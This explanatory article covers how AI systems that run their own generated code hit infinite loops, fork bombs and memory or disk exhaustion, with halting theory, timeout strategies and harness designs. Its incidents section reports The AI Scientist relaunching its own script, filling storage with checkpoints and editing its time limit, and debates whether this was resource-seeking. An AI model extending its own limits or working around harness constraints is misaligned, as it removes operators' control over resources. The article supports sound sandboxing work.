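# Infinite loops, fork bombs and memory exhaustion when AI systems run the programs they generate

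## How running generated programs can exhaust a machine

Many AI systems write computer programs, run them, and use the results to decide what to write or keep next. Most of these programs finish in a fraction of a second, but a few run forever or use up the computer's memory, disk space or process numbers. The best-known problems are infinite loops, memory exhaustion and fork bombs, which are programs that start copies of themselves, which start more copies, until the machine can start no more. All of these problems are much older than machine-written code. A self-copying program called RABBITS reportedly overloaded a Burroughs mainframe at the University of Washington in 1969. Language models increase the scale, since one system may run a million programs that no person has read.

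A candidate is a program that a model or search procedure generates and a system runs in order to judge it. The harness is the software that runs candidates, applies limits and scores the outcome. A runaway program is a candidate that would keep using time, memory, processes or disk without any useful bound if nothing stopped it.

### Writing, running and scoring

Some systems use this loop to search over programs. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) presents FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that starts from a simple program and a function that scores it. A language model receives a couple of the better programs so far and writes a new one. An evaluator runs the new program on a set of inputs, and the program and its score go into a database that supplies the next prompt. FunSearch discards any program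 that exceeds its time or memory limit or returns an invalid answer. The published results took about a million samples from the model, and a typical experiment used 150 evaluators, which five servers can handle by running up to 32 each.

Some newer searches run far fewer candidates and use more resources on each. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) allows a run 90 formal evaluations beyond the starting program, and evaluations that fail or time out count toward that limit. In *Evolving Executable Pipeline Programs for AutoML with Language Models* (2026), each candidate is a whole machine-learning pipeline and is allowed an hour, or four hours on heavy tasks.

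Reinforcement learning on code uses the loop to change the model itself. The model writes a program, the harness runs it against hidden tests, and training makes programs like the successful ones more likely. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) treat this recipe as established when the aim is correct code. Training is meant to raise a number called the reward, which in the conventional set-up is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*).

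Many of these systems use group-relative training, which compares each answer with other answers to the same problem. The standard version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of programs for one problem and computes an "advantage" for each program i from its reward rᵢ:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely in future and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 4 programs in a group of 16 pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing program gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Li and colleagues sampled 16 programs for each of 64 problems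 at every step, for 768 steps, or nearly 800,000 programs in one training run.

The third setting is the agent, a language model that acts through tools such as a command line. In the cycle that Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe for coding agents in *AgentCgroup*, the model reasons about the current state and emits a request, the surrounding software starts a process inside a container (an isolated environment with its own files and processes), and the output goes back to the model for the next step. Often nobody scores these runs, because the agent is compiling something or running a test suite to get on with its task. *LEGO-RL* (2026) trains coding agents with reinforcement learning, giving every attempt a fresh container and scoring the final state of the code.

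Generated programs are usually checked by testing their output, which doesn't measure how much time or memory they used. For example, a program that adds up the numbers from 1 to a billion with a formula prints the same answer as one that first stores them all in a list, which takes at least 8 GB at 8 bytes per number. Harnesses therefore also check how the program runs. In the benchmark of Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, a solution passes a test case only if it exits cleanly, finishes within a time limit and gives an acceptable output. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, likewise list excessive run time or memory use as a failure separate from compilation errors, crashes and wrong output. Their study of 86,726 faulty generated programs excludes timeouts, because timeouts don't produce the kind of error message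 that makes other failures easy to classify.

### How each failure arises

*time(7)*, a page of the Linux manual, defines real time, commonly called wall-clock time, as time measured from some fixed point, such as the start of a process. It defines process time as the amount of CPU time a process has used. Either can exceed the other. A program that sleeps for a minute uses a minute of wall-clock time and almost no CPU time, while a program that keeps eight processor cores busy uses eight seconds of CPU time every second.

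In the simplest kind of infinite loop, the exit condition never becomes true. A common mistake in binary search can cause this. The program keeps two positions, low and high, and looks at the midpoint between them. If the target is further up, low should move to the position just after the midpoint. If the code moves low to the midpoint itself, the search can run normally until low is 3 and high is 4. The midpoint, rounded down, is then 3, so low stays at 3 and the loop repeats forever. A loop that starts at zero and adds 0.1 until the total equals exactly 1 also never ends, because ten additions in ordinary floating-point arithmetic give 0.9999999999999999 and the eleventh overshoots 1. No general method can identify every such program in advance, so harnesses run the programs and wait to see whether they finish.

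Other programs would eventually finish, but too late to be useful. A program that finds the best subset of n items by checking every subset must check 2ⁿ subsets. At ten million subsets a second, 20 items take a tenth of a second, 30 take nearly two minutes, 40 take thirty hours, and 60 take more than 3,600 years. The program is correct, so it passes any test with few enough items to finish in time.

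Sayeedi and colleagues paired 12 problems for which no fast algorithm is known with similar problems that have one, and gave both kinds to language models. On the hard problems, allowing ten times as much running time raised accuracy only from 28.5% to 31.9%. They conclude that most of the failures came from wrong or broken programs. That seems right, but exponential growth would also limit the gain, since ten times as much running time lets the subset search above handle only about three more items.

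A program can also hang while waiting for input. If generated code reads from the keyboard and the harness leaves the input open but sends nothing, the program waits forever. It uses almost no CPU time while it waits, so it never reaches a CPU-time limit, and only a wall-clock limit will stop it. Agents have the same problem when a command waits for a confirmation or a password. Hugging Face's *code_eval / execute.py*, a runner for generated Python, replaces the standard input with an object that raises an error when the program tries to read it, so the program crashes instead of hanging. *CodeDance* (2025), whose model answers questions about images by writing code, disables blocking input and by default also stops any call after 15 seconds of wall-clock time.

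Fork bombs take their name from the way Unix-like systems start processes. A process "forks" by making a copy of itself, which continues from the same line of code. Suppose a program is meant to start 15 workers by forking once in each of 15 passes through a loop, but it lacks the line that makes each copy leave the loop. The copies then keep forking too, so the number of processes doubles with each pass, reaching 2¹⁵ = 32,768 after the fifteenth. If the loop is endless, the code sets no limit on the doubling.

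The number 32,768 is also a traditional Linux limit. Arch Linux's */proc/sys/kernel/* manual page gives it as the default for pid_max, a setting that caps the total number of processes and threads on the system. Since other software already uses some of the process IDs, the machine runs out during the fifteenth round of doubling, if memory lasts that long. On 64-bit systems, an administrator can raise the setting to 2²², about 4.2 million. Red Hat's *Why the value of kernel.pid_max is seen as 4194304* reports 32,768 on version 7 of the company's Linux and the higher figure from version 8.2 on. The higher limit is 128 times as large, which allows seven more doublings. If a round took 10 milliseconds, the processes would reach the lower limit within 0.15 seconds, long before a 10-second time limit expired.

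A program can use up memory gradually by adding to a list on every pass of a loop. For example, a graph search that doesn't mark visited nodes keeps adding the same nodes to its queue. A single line of code can also exhaust memory by creating a table with a row and a column for each of 100,000 items, which holds 10 billion numbers and takes up 80 GB at 8 bytes each. Nogueira and colleagues found that generated code often omits basic checks on its input, and they list resource exhaustion as a possible result. The simplest example is a program that reads a size from its input and reserves that much memory without checking it.

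*Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács, 2025) reports that an agent solving code-breaking puzzles wrote Python that tried to put every six-character ASCII string into a list. Even with only the 95 printable characters, there are 95⁶ such strings, about 735 billion, which would take 4.4 terabytes at one byte per character. The server ran the code, and the container crashed. The researchers also noticed that hints made smaller models more prone to writing such brute-force scripts. A time limit does not reliably stop a program before it runs out of memory. Zheng and colleagues measured coding agents doing ordinary work and saw memory use change by as much as 2.9 GB within one second. Ten seconds of growth at that rate would take 29 GB.

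A disk usually fills more slowly, but the files remain after the process has ended. A loop that logs the same 100-byte error message a million times a second writes 100 MB a second, or 720 GB in two hours. Checkpoints, the saved copies of a model in training, fill a disk with fewer, larger files. A model with 7 billion parameters takes 14 GB at two bytes per parameter, so a script that saves a hundred checkpoints and deletes none needs 1.4 TB. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the smallest model entered a loop that filled the disk in a preliminary run, after which the researchers capped the space their agents could write to.

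Generated programs can exhaust a machine without any ill intent. Programmers have always made mistakes such as forgetting the +1 in a binary search or writing a brute-force solution that was fine for ten items, and models learn from their code. In a copy of the runner for HumanEval, a widely used set of Python problems, hosted by Imperial College London, a comment describes overtly malicious behaviour by generated code as "highly unlikely", but the surrounding lines set a time limit and disable functions that could do damage. The Hugging Face runner lists fork bombs among the things it guards against.

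### What a few hanging programs cost

Suppose a batch has 1,000 candidate programs, about the size of one training step in the experiments of Li and colleagues, and each worker runs one program at a time. If 980 programs finish in 0.2 seconds each and 20 hang until a 10-second limit stops them, the 980 use 196 worker-seconds and the 20 use 200. The hanging programs are 2% of the batch but take just over half of the worker time. Their share depends heavily on the limit, and would be 17% with a 2-second limit and 86% with a 60-second limit.

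A few hanging programs can delay a whole batch. With 64 workers, 1,000 programs that take 0.2 seconds each would finish in 3.2 seconds. If 20 of them hang and the timeout is 10 seconds, the batch takes at least 10 seconds, and so does any training step that needs every score. *Code-A1* (2026), which trains one model to write code and another to write tests for it, also sets a 10-second limit to prevent training bottlenecks.

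Without the limit, every hanging program keeps its worker for good. Each batch removes 20 of the 64 workers, so only 4 remain after the third. The fourth hanging program in the fourth batch takes the last one, and the run stops without an error message. With ten times as many workers, this would happen at the end of the 32nd batch instead. Processor load at that point depends on the bug. In the 64-worker case, 64 infinite loops keep 64 cores at full load, while 64 programs waiting for input use almost no processor time.

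### Damage beyond the program itself

A candidate program that times out yields no answer, and the timeout shows only that the program needed more than 10 seconds. Killing and restarting an agent does more harm because, as Zheng and colleagues point out, it destroys the context the agent has accumulated over the task.

A faulty program can disrupt other candidates on the same machine. When 32 evaluators share a server, as in FunSearch, one program that takes all the memory can crash the other 31, and one that occupies every core can slow a correct program until it exceeds its time limit. Chambon and colleagues reran unchanged programs on the same tests, using computers that were also doing training work, and found that each program's speed ranking against a fixed set of human solutions moved by 41.2 percentage points on average. They moved the timed runs to a separate cluster. The interference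 came from the training system's own work, so the figure shows how much contention can distort a measurement but gives little indication of how often candidates cause it. *LEGO-RL* caps CPU and memory for each attempt, and sends some temporary files to memory so that simultaneous attempts do not compete for the disk.

Damage to the harness is worse, since it can affect every score. After a fork bomb, the harness may be unable to start the process that would clean up, and it cannot write results if the disk is full. *Code-A1* handles failures of its sandbox, the isolated service that runs the programs. A supervisor script checks the service every 30 seconds and restarts it when something looks wrong. A failed execution gets up to five attempts, with a 60-second pause before each retry, and a sample that still does not respond receives a reward of zero. Retries help when the service itself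 is unreliable, but if the candidate program brought the service down, each retry runs that program again.

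## Whether halting can be predicted, and how long to wait

A harness cannot always identify hanging programs in advance and skip them. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. This question is called the halting problem.

### What Turing's argument rules out

Suppose someone has written a program H that takes any program p and any input x, always stops, and correctly reports whether p would stop on x. It is then easy to write a second program, D, that takes a program p and uses H to check whether p would stop when run on its own code. D enters an endless loop if H reports that p would stop, and stops at once if H reports that p would run forever.

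When D runs on its own code, it stops only if H reported that it would run forever, and it runs forever only if H reported that it would stop. H is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist. Calude and Stay, in *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, point out that running a program is enough to recognise that it halts, so the main difficulty is detecting programs that don't.

Turing's argument assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, and a program that returns to the same state, with no new input, will loop forever. The faulty binary search described earlier does this on every pass, so a monitor that compared successive states would catch it immediately. The loop that adds 0.1 and waits for exactly 1 is much harder to catch this way, because its total keeps changing until it is so large that adding 0.1 has no effect. That takes about 10¹⁶ additions,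 or nearly four months at a billion a second. A machine with one gigabyte of memory has about 2 to the power of 8 billion states, so a program could run far too long to wait for it to repeat one.

Turing's result still allows proofs about particular programs. The usual method is to find a ranking function, a quantity that falls on every pass through a loop and cannot keep falling forever. *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a loop that runs while x is positive, subtracting y from x and then adding 1 to y on each pass. If x starts at 1 and y at −3, x climbs to 7 before it falls, and the loop ends after eight passes. No linear formula in x and y falls on every pass, but the proof can be split into two phases. While y is zero or negative, −y falls, and once y is positive, x falls. The proof covers every starting value, as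 long as the numbers never overflow. Every deterministic program that always halts has a ranking function, but finding one is in general as hard as the halting problem.

Another option is a language in which every program stops. If functions cannot call themselves and every loop's number of passes is fixed before it starts, endless loops are impossible. However, some programs that always halt, such as an interpreter for the language itself, cannot be written in it. A program may also run for a very long time before it stops. Ten nested loops of 1,000 passes each make 10³⁰ passes, which would take about 30 trillion years at a billion passes a second.

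A time limit replaces the halting problem with the easier question of whether a program stops within T steps, which anyone can answer by running it for T steps.

### How long random programs run

Suppose a program has run for some time without stopping. Calude and Stay illustrate the chance that it will stop later with a toy machine that has just eight programs, each 3 bits long. Two of them halt at step 1, four more halt at steps 8, 14, 15 and 16, and two never halt. At step 5, six programs are still running and four of those will halt, so a program still running at that point halts later with probability 4/6. The probability falls as the wait gets longer:

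| After step | Halted so far | Still running | Will halt later | Chance of halting later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| 8 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 14 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 15 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| 16 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0% |

Filling in this table requires knowing which programs never halt. No procedure can compute the longest time that a halting program of N bits takes on a general-purpose machine. If one could, we could solve the halting problem by running each program for that long.

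Calude and Stay get a computable waiting time by making two assumptions. They take every N-bit program to be equally likely, and they assume a probability distribution ρ over running times whose tail a computer can calculate. For any k, they can then compute a time T such that the probability of halting at or after T is below 2⁻ᵏ. The proof is short. A program has at most one exact halting time, so the chance that a time drawn from ρ is that halting time and is also at least T cannot exceed the total probability ρ gives to such times:

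P(halting at T or later) ≤ ρ(T) + ρ(T+1) + ρ(T+2) + … < 2⁻ᵏ

This bound comes almost entirely from the assumption about running times. Suppose ρ gives step 1 a probability of 1/2, step 2 a probability of 1/4, and so on. The bound for halting after step 5 is then 1/32, or about 3%, although four of the six programs still running in the toy example do halt later. The figures differ because ρ gave steps 8 to 16 very little weight before anyone looked at the programs. Calude and Stay call the choice of distribution "paramount".

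They also give an argument that doesn't depend on ρ. Adding a counter to an N-bit program that halts gives a slightly longer program that prints the halting time, so that time has a description of roughly N bits. Most very large numbers have no description that short. So after about 2²ᴺ steps, an N-bit program can halt only at the rare times that have such short descriptions. But for a program of 100 bits, or about 13 typed characters, that threshold is more than 10⁶⁰ steps.

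One of their examples is a 7,780-bit program that runs forever if and only if the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, is true. The threshold for this program is more than 2¹⁵⁵⁶⁰ steps. No computer could run it for that long, but a mathematical proof could settle whether it halts without running it.

The fraction of random programs that halt depends on the machine. Langdon and Poli (2006), in *The Halting Probability in von Neumann Architectures*, studied T7, a small computer with seven kinds of instruction. They estimated that the fraction shrinks toward zero as programs get longer, on the order of 1/√L for programs of L instructions. If the constant is close to 1, about one program in 10 halts at 100 instructions and one in 1,000 at a million. Those that halt execute about √L instructions. Poli and Langdon (2006), in *Efficient Markov chain model of machine code program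 execution and halting*, describe a model that calculates both quantities for programs of millions of instructions and closely fits the measured results.

A rough argument shows where the square root comes from. In a random program of L instructions, jumps land roughly anywhere. After k instructions have run, the chance that a jump lands on one of them is about k/L, so a repeat becomes likely once k reaches about √L, and the program then usually loops forever. To halt, it must jump close enough to its end to run off it before it starts to loop. Each jump has a chance of order 1/L of doing that, and the program makes only about √L jumps before looping, so its overall chance of halting is of order 1/√L.

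Code from a language model behaves differently from random strings of instructions. The model learns from programs that people wrote to finish, so it produces working loop counters far more often. Nobody knows the distribution of running times in advance either, because it depends on the problem, the size of the input and the model, and reinforcement learning changes the model during training.

The people who run a harness can instead measure how many of the programs they kill would have finished with more time. They could rerun a random sample of 200 programs killed at 10 seconds, this time with a limit of 100 seconds. If three finish, about 1.5% of the programs that timed out would have finished within 100 seconds. The other 197 might still finish later, but the measurement is enough to decide whether raising the limit to 100 seconds is worthwhile.

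### Searching without a fixed limit

Doubling avoids having to choose a limit in advance. The program first runs with a limit of 1 step, then restarts with limits of 2, 4, 8 and so on until it finishes. Suppose it needs t steps and 2ᵐ is the first limit that is long enough. The limit before it was too short, so 2ᵐ is less than 2t, and all the limits together come to

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵐ = 2ᵐ⁺¹ − 1 < 4t

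A program that needs 513 steps is close to the worst case. The limits on its runs add up to 2,047 steps, 3.99 times what it needs. The runs actually take only 1,536 steps, because the last one ends when the program finishes.

Doubling the limit would never end for a program that never stops, so a harness that must score every candidate still needs a final cut-off. Doubling can also take longer than using a single limit. In the earlier batch of 1,000 programs, each of the 20 hanging programs ran for 10 seconds under a single limit, but would run for a total of 15 seconds under limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds. Doubling is more useful when the search can end at the first success, because it tries every candidate briefly before spending long on any of them.

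Leonid Levin's universal search, published in 1973, extends doubling to all possible programs at once. It applies to problems where a proposed answer is easy to check. Programs are written in a code in which no program is the beginning of another, which guarantees that the sum of 2⁻ˡ over all programs, where l is a program's length in bits, is at most 1. In phase i, every program of length l up to i runs for 2ⁱ⁻ˡ steps, so each extra bit of length halves a program's share of the time. The cost of the whole phase is at most

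2ⁱ × (sum of 2⁻ˡ over all programs) ≤ 2ⁱ

Suppose some program of length l finds and checks the answer in t steps. It succeeds in the first phase in which 2ⁱ⁻ˡ is at least t, and in that phase 2ⁱ is less than 2 × 2ˡ × t. All the phases up to that point cost less than twice as much as the bound on the last one, which gives

total steps < 4 × 2ˡ × t

This is the doubling bound multiplied by 2ˡ, because the right program isn't known in advance. The bound holds for every program that solves the problem, so the search takes no longer than the smallest of these bounds. If a 10-bit program solves the problem in 1,000 steps, the search is guaranteed to succeed within about 4.1 million steps, compared with 4.2 billion for a 20-bit program that takes equally long.

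Universal search therefore favours short, fast programs by design, counting one extra bit of program length as much as a doubling of the running time. A search can also favour candidates because they finish sooner, whatever their quality, even if nobody chose such a rule. This tendency is called evaluation-time bias.

For programs of ordinary size, the factor 2ˡ is too large to be practical. A 100-byte program has 800 bits, and 2⁸⁰⁰ is about 10²⁴¹. Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, studied whether this exponential dependence on program length could be made polynomial. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) applies the theory to AI agents, again starting from a universal solver that does essentially as well as the best solver for each task.

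A good guess about which programs are likely to work can greatly shorten the search. If each program's share of the time is its probability P under some model, instead of 2⁻ˡ, the same derivation gives a bound of 4t/P. *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (2018) uses this idea in LevinTS, a search method guided by a policy that assigns probabilities to sequences of actions. The probability of the sequences that reach the goal bounds the number of positions the search must examine. If a language model gives a correct 100-byte program a probability of one in a million, the factor multiplying t in the bound falls from about 10²⁴¹ to four million.

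An ordinary harness does something close to this. It samples programs from a model and runs each for up to a fixed time T. A program with probability P turns up after 1/P samples on average, so finding it takes at most T/P of running time on average, provided T is long enough for it to finish. Levin's method replaces T in this bound with 4t, where t is the time the program needs to finish.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver adds learning across a sequence of tasks. It stores successful programs so that later ones can reuse them, and a program can change the probabilities of the instructions that follow it. No program it tests gets more time than its probability multiplied by the total search time. In experiments it learned to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs, with any number of disks. The shortest solution for 30 disks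 has more than a billion moves. Reusing code from earlier tasks made the search about 1,000 times faster.

### Language models as predictors

Language models can also predict from the code whether a program will halt. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) tested them on 2,328 C programs from the 2025 International Competition on Software Verification. About two-thirds of the programs terminate, meaning that they stop on every possible input.

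The contest awards 2 points for a correct "terminates" and deducts 32 for a wrong one. A correct "does not terminate" earns 1 point if it comes with valid formal evidence and nothing otherwise, while a wrong one loses 16. "Unknown" scores zero. Answering "terminates" therefore raises the expected score only if that answer is more than 94% likely to be right.

Sultan and colleagues kept a model's verdict only if ten sampled answers agreed, and otherwise counted it as "unknown". Out of a possible 4,079, GPT-5 scored 3,520 with this method and 3,211 with single answers, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448 and 2,737. The older GPT-4o, which does not reason before it answers, scored 546 with this method and −5,145 with single answers. The specialised tool PROTON scored 3,685, and the next best tool, UAutomizer, scored 3,334.

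The models were much worse at providing evidence. For a non-terminating program, the contest requires a graph describing an endless path through the code, which a separate tool can check. GPT-5 gave valid evidence for 41.4% of its correct non-termination answers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 40.7%. These figures are probably somewhat low, because Sultan and colleagues used only one checking tool, while the contest accepts evidence approved by any of several. Still, a harness that acted only on checked evidence would ignore more than half of the correct warnings.

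Scores also fell as programs got longer. GPT-5 failed on 15% of one group of multi-threaded programs, but on almost none of the programs built from simple loops, arrays or recursion.

In *CWM*, Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025) tested its Code World Model on 115 terminating and 115 non-terminating Python programs. The model had been trained partly on line-by-line records of running Python programs. To get credit for a non-termination answer, it had to supply an input on which the program ran past 5 seconds, and the program had to be labelled non-terminating. With reasoning, the model scored 94%, the same as the similar-sized Qwen3-32B. Without reasoning, Code World Model scored 37% and Qwen3-32B scored 49%, both below the 50% they would have scored by always answering "terminates". The team cautions that the programs were small and that real software typically has hundreds or thousands of terminating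 loops for every non-terminating one.

More recent models can also write termination proofs. In the RAINFALL system of Li, Hu and colleagues, a language model proposes a ranking function by filling four gaps in the program's code, and a conventional verifier checks it. If the check fails, the model receives the reason, often with a counterexample, and tries again, for up to six attempts in total. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the system proved termination for 333 of 358 programs, 302 of them at the first attempt. PROTON 2.1 alone proved 311, and together the two systems proved 346. On a subset of 170 programs, RAINFALL proved 163 with GPT-5.5, 161 with DeepSeek and 160 with Claude Opus 4.7.

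These results are more useful to a harness than an unchecked verdict, because the verifier rejects wrong proofs. But every program in the test halts and has only one loop. Failing to find a proof also doesn't show that a program runs forever. Successful proofs took 57 seconds on average, and the proof system itself needed time limits of 60 seconds for each check and 30 minutes for each program.

### Prediction in place of a time limit

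Suppose a predictor that is right 94% of the time on both kinds of program is run on the earlier batch, in which 980 programs finish and 20 hang. It would flag about 19 of the hanging programs, but also about 59 of those that finish, so about three out of four flagged programs would be false alarms. If only one program in 1,000 hung, about one flagged program in 65 would actually hang.

Skipping the flagged programs in this batch would save about 190 worker-seconds otherwise spent on hanging programs, but lose 59 usable results. The predictor would also miss about one hanging program, which would occupy a worker forever without a time limit. Predictions take time too. In tests by Sultan and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged about 1,400 tokens per answer, whereas most programs in the batch run in 0.2 seconds.

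Even a perfect halting predictor would accept programs that finish too late. The subset search that needs more than 3,600 years for 60 items does halt, and a ranking function could prove it. Conversely, a program that loops forever only on negative numbers is harmless if the test inputs include no negative numbers. The useful prediction for a harness is whether the program will finish on those inputs before the deadline.

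Predicting how running time grows with input size would be closer to what the harness needs, but the FAIR CodeGen Team found this difficult too. Its model scored 41.3% on a test that required correct answers for every growth-rate class among a problem's solutions. Even a correct answer would not give the running time in seconds, which also depends on the machine and the details of the code.

Predicting whether a program will halt looks more promising when each run can take a long time. If 2% of candidates hang and the time limit is one hour, perfect predictions would save an average of 72 seconds per candidate, so a prediction that took a minute would use up most of that saving. If 20% hang, the average saving rises to 12 minutes. The harness would still need its time limit to stop hanging programs that an imperfect predictor missed. It could also move programs predicted to hang to the back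 of the queue instead of discarding them, so a false alarm would only delay a good program.

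## Recorded incidents

Most runaway programs leave only a log entry. A few appear in published papers, usually because they did damage or surprised their developers. The best documented come from The AI Scientist, a system that the Tokyo company Sakana AI released with university researchers in August 2024.

### The AI Scientist

The system automated machine-learning research from idea to finished paper. It started with a template, a short human-written program for training a small model. A language model proposed an experiment, and a coding assistant called Aider edited the template's main file, experiment.py, to carry it out. The harness ran the file and returned the results. If a run failed or timed out, the harness passed the error to Aider to fix, up to four times. The system used 2024 language models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

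The 2024 paper *The AI Scientist* reports three kinds of incident. In one run, the generated code made a system call that relaunched the experiment file, and Python processes multiplied until someone intervened. In another, the edited code saved a checkpoint after every training update and used nearly a terabyte of storage. When some experiments exceeded their time limit, the system tried to extend the limit instead of shortening the run. The paper says the system had "minimal direct sandboxing", meaning little isolation from the rest of the machine, and recommends containers, restricted internet access and limits on storage.

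*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected AI behaviour, identifies the relaunching call as os.system, a Python function that runs a command and waits for it to finish. If each copy of the script makes the call once, the copies form a chain, and every earlier copy stays in memory while it waits for the next. After 15 rounds there are 16 copies, compared with 32,768 for a fork bomb that doubles each time. A person has a better chance of stopping a chain before it exhausts the machine, although each waiting copy may still hold a dataset or a trained model.

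Saving a checkpoint at every update can use this much space even for a small model. With ten million parameters at four bytes each, 25,000 checkpoints take up a terabyte. Checkpoints often also store two numbers per parameter for the training algorithm, and then about 8,300 take up the same space.

Dharna and colleagues show one edit that raised the time limit from two hours per experiment to four. The harness allowed up to five experiments per idea and four retries for each, so an idea could run for up to 50 hours under the original limit and would have had up to 100 under the new one.

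The 2024 paper says that people had to stop the relaunching script, while the developers' later statement in Dharna and colleagues says that it crashed and that the code ran in a "controlled sandbox". Both accounts of the ending could be true, since a script can crash after people start to intervene. On the sandbox, the 2024 paper is more convincing because it was written closer to the events and admits a weakness. The later statement isn't an independent check, as Jeff Clune and Cong Lu worked on both papers.

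### The dispute over the edits

Sakana AI described the edits as the system's attempts to improve its chance of success, including by "modifying and launching its own execution script". In *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz interpreted the three incidents together as a system obtaining more computing time, more storage and more copies of itself. On this reading, they are an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same useful things, such as resources. Mowshowitz called the example harmless but thought it foreshadowed real problems. The post also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who thought the interpretation depended on how well the system understood what it was trying to do.

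A commenter on the same post, nostalgebraist, examined the released prompts and code and disagreed. They contain no instruction to leave the time limit alone, and the model is not told that there is one. The phrase "its own execution script" is also misleading, because the released harness, which enforces the time limit, is a separate file that the model could not edit. The published screenshot shows a change to a timer inside experiment.py, which the model was instructed to edit. The released templates contain similar timing code but no limit, so the screenshot probably shows an earlier version.

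nostalgebraist blames the relaunch on an ambiguous instruction. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) print the prompt in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*. In it, the developers tell the model that after each change "we will run the command" that starts experiment.py, and then, in capitals, that the proposed change must use this command format. They meant that the harness would run the command and that the edited file had to work with it, but a model could easily think the change should include the command. The model's explanation beside its edit fits this reading, since it says the edit was meant to start the next experiment automatically when the current one finishes.

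Chris Lu, the paper's lead author, confirmed part of this to The Stack, a technology news site, saying that the prompts never mentioned the two-hour limit and that the system "wasn't aware of the constraints". However, Lu explained the relaunch as another way around the time limit. There is nothing about gaining time in the model's explanation, and a script gets no extra time by waiting for its copy to finish, so the ambiguous prompt seems the better explanation.

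Before the model tried to extend the time limit, it had received an error message reporting that a run had timed out after 7,200 seconds. In explaining the edit, it cited this message and proposed either increasing the limit or handling timeouts in some other way. The harness had presented the timeout as an error to fix, but hadn't specified that the fix had to be a faster experiment. Another commenter compared the edit to a junior engineer lengthening a timeout to make a failing test pass.

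The checkpoints are the weakest evidence for resource-seeking. Thousands of copies of a half-trained model were useless for the experiment, and there is no sign that the system had another use for the space. As nostalgebraist argues, saving them simply wasted storage.

The released prompts contain no rule against extending the time limit, and the system had little sandboxing to escape from. The published evidence is therefore enough to reject claims that the system knowingly broke a stated rule or escaped from a sandbox. It doesn't establish why the model tried to extend the limit instead of making the program faster. The screenshots match none of the released experiment logs, according to nostalgebraist, so outsiders cannot reconstruct everything the model saw.

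Researchers could learn more from a controlled experiment that runs the same tasks hundreds of times with the original prompt, with a prompt that says the time limit is fixed, and with one that says only the harness may start a run. If the relaunches disappeared with the last prompt, the original prompt's ambiguity would be the likely cause. If the model kept extending the limit despite clear instructions not to, that would be much stronger evidence of a system overriding its constraints.

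### How later research agents run code

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version of the system that no longer needs a template. A language model writes the whole script, and the harness immediately runs it in a Python interpreter, with several experiments in parallel. If a script fails, the harness records the error and marks that attempt as "buggy", and a later attempt may try to repair it.

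In the newer version, described in a 2026 paper by Yamada and colleagues, each experiment may run for up to an hour, and the prompt now states this limit. Prompts for later attempts also include feedback on how long the code took. A separate driver process launches the experiments and watches for timeouts, and generated code may read and write files only in its own working directory. If the system enforces that restriction, a script can no longer relaunch itself through the operating system. A script could still fill its working directory with a terabyte of checkpoints unless something also limits the directory's size.

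In its third stage, the newer version also suggests making experiments more complex if they finish in much less than their allotted time. This makes sense for research, since a very short run may be trivial, but it pushes experiments closer to the time limit and probably causes more timeouts.

Other research agents have stricter controls. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) runs each experiment in its own container, with 8 GB of memory and a default time limit of 5 to 10 minutes, and removes the container afterwards. It also checks each script for forbidden calls before running it, including os.system, the call used in the relaunch. Its published list of forbidden calls doesn't include os.fork, which directly copies a running process, so a cap on the number of processes would still be useful.

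The agent in *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) sets its own timeout, up to a fixed ceiling. This seems a sensible response to models editing time limits, because an agent with a slow but useful experiment can get more time without changing the harness. The system also monitors the code's storage use and enforces a hard limit on it.

### Older cases from evolutionary search

Programs were exploiting resource limits long before language models began writing code. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes a 1997 competition in a graduate AI class at the University of Texas at Austin. Students submitted programs that played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. Most used conventional search, but one entry was a neural network trained by simulated evolution.

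The network computed the coordinates of its moves using units with an exponential output, so a modest change inside the network could produce an enormous coordinate. An input of 14, for example, gives e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. Through evolution, the network came to open with a very distant move, which won many games. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the new square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game.

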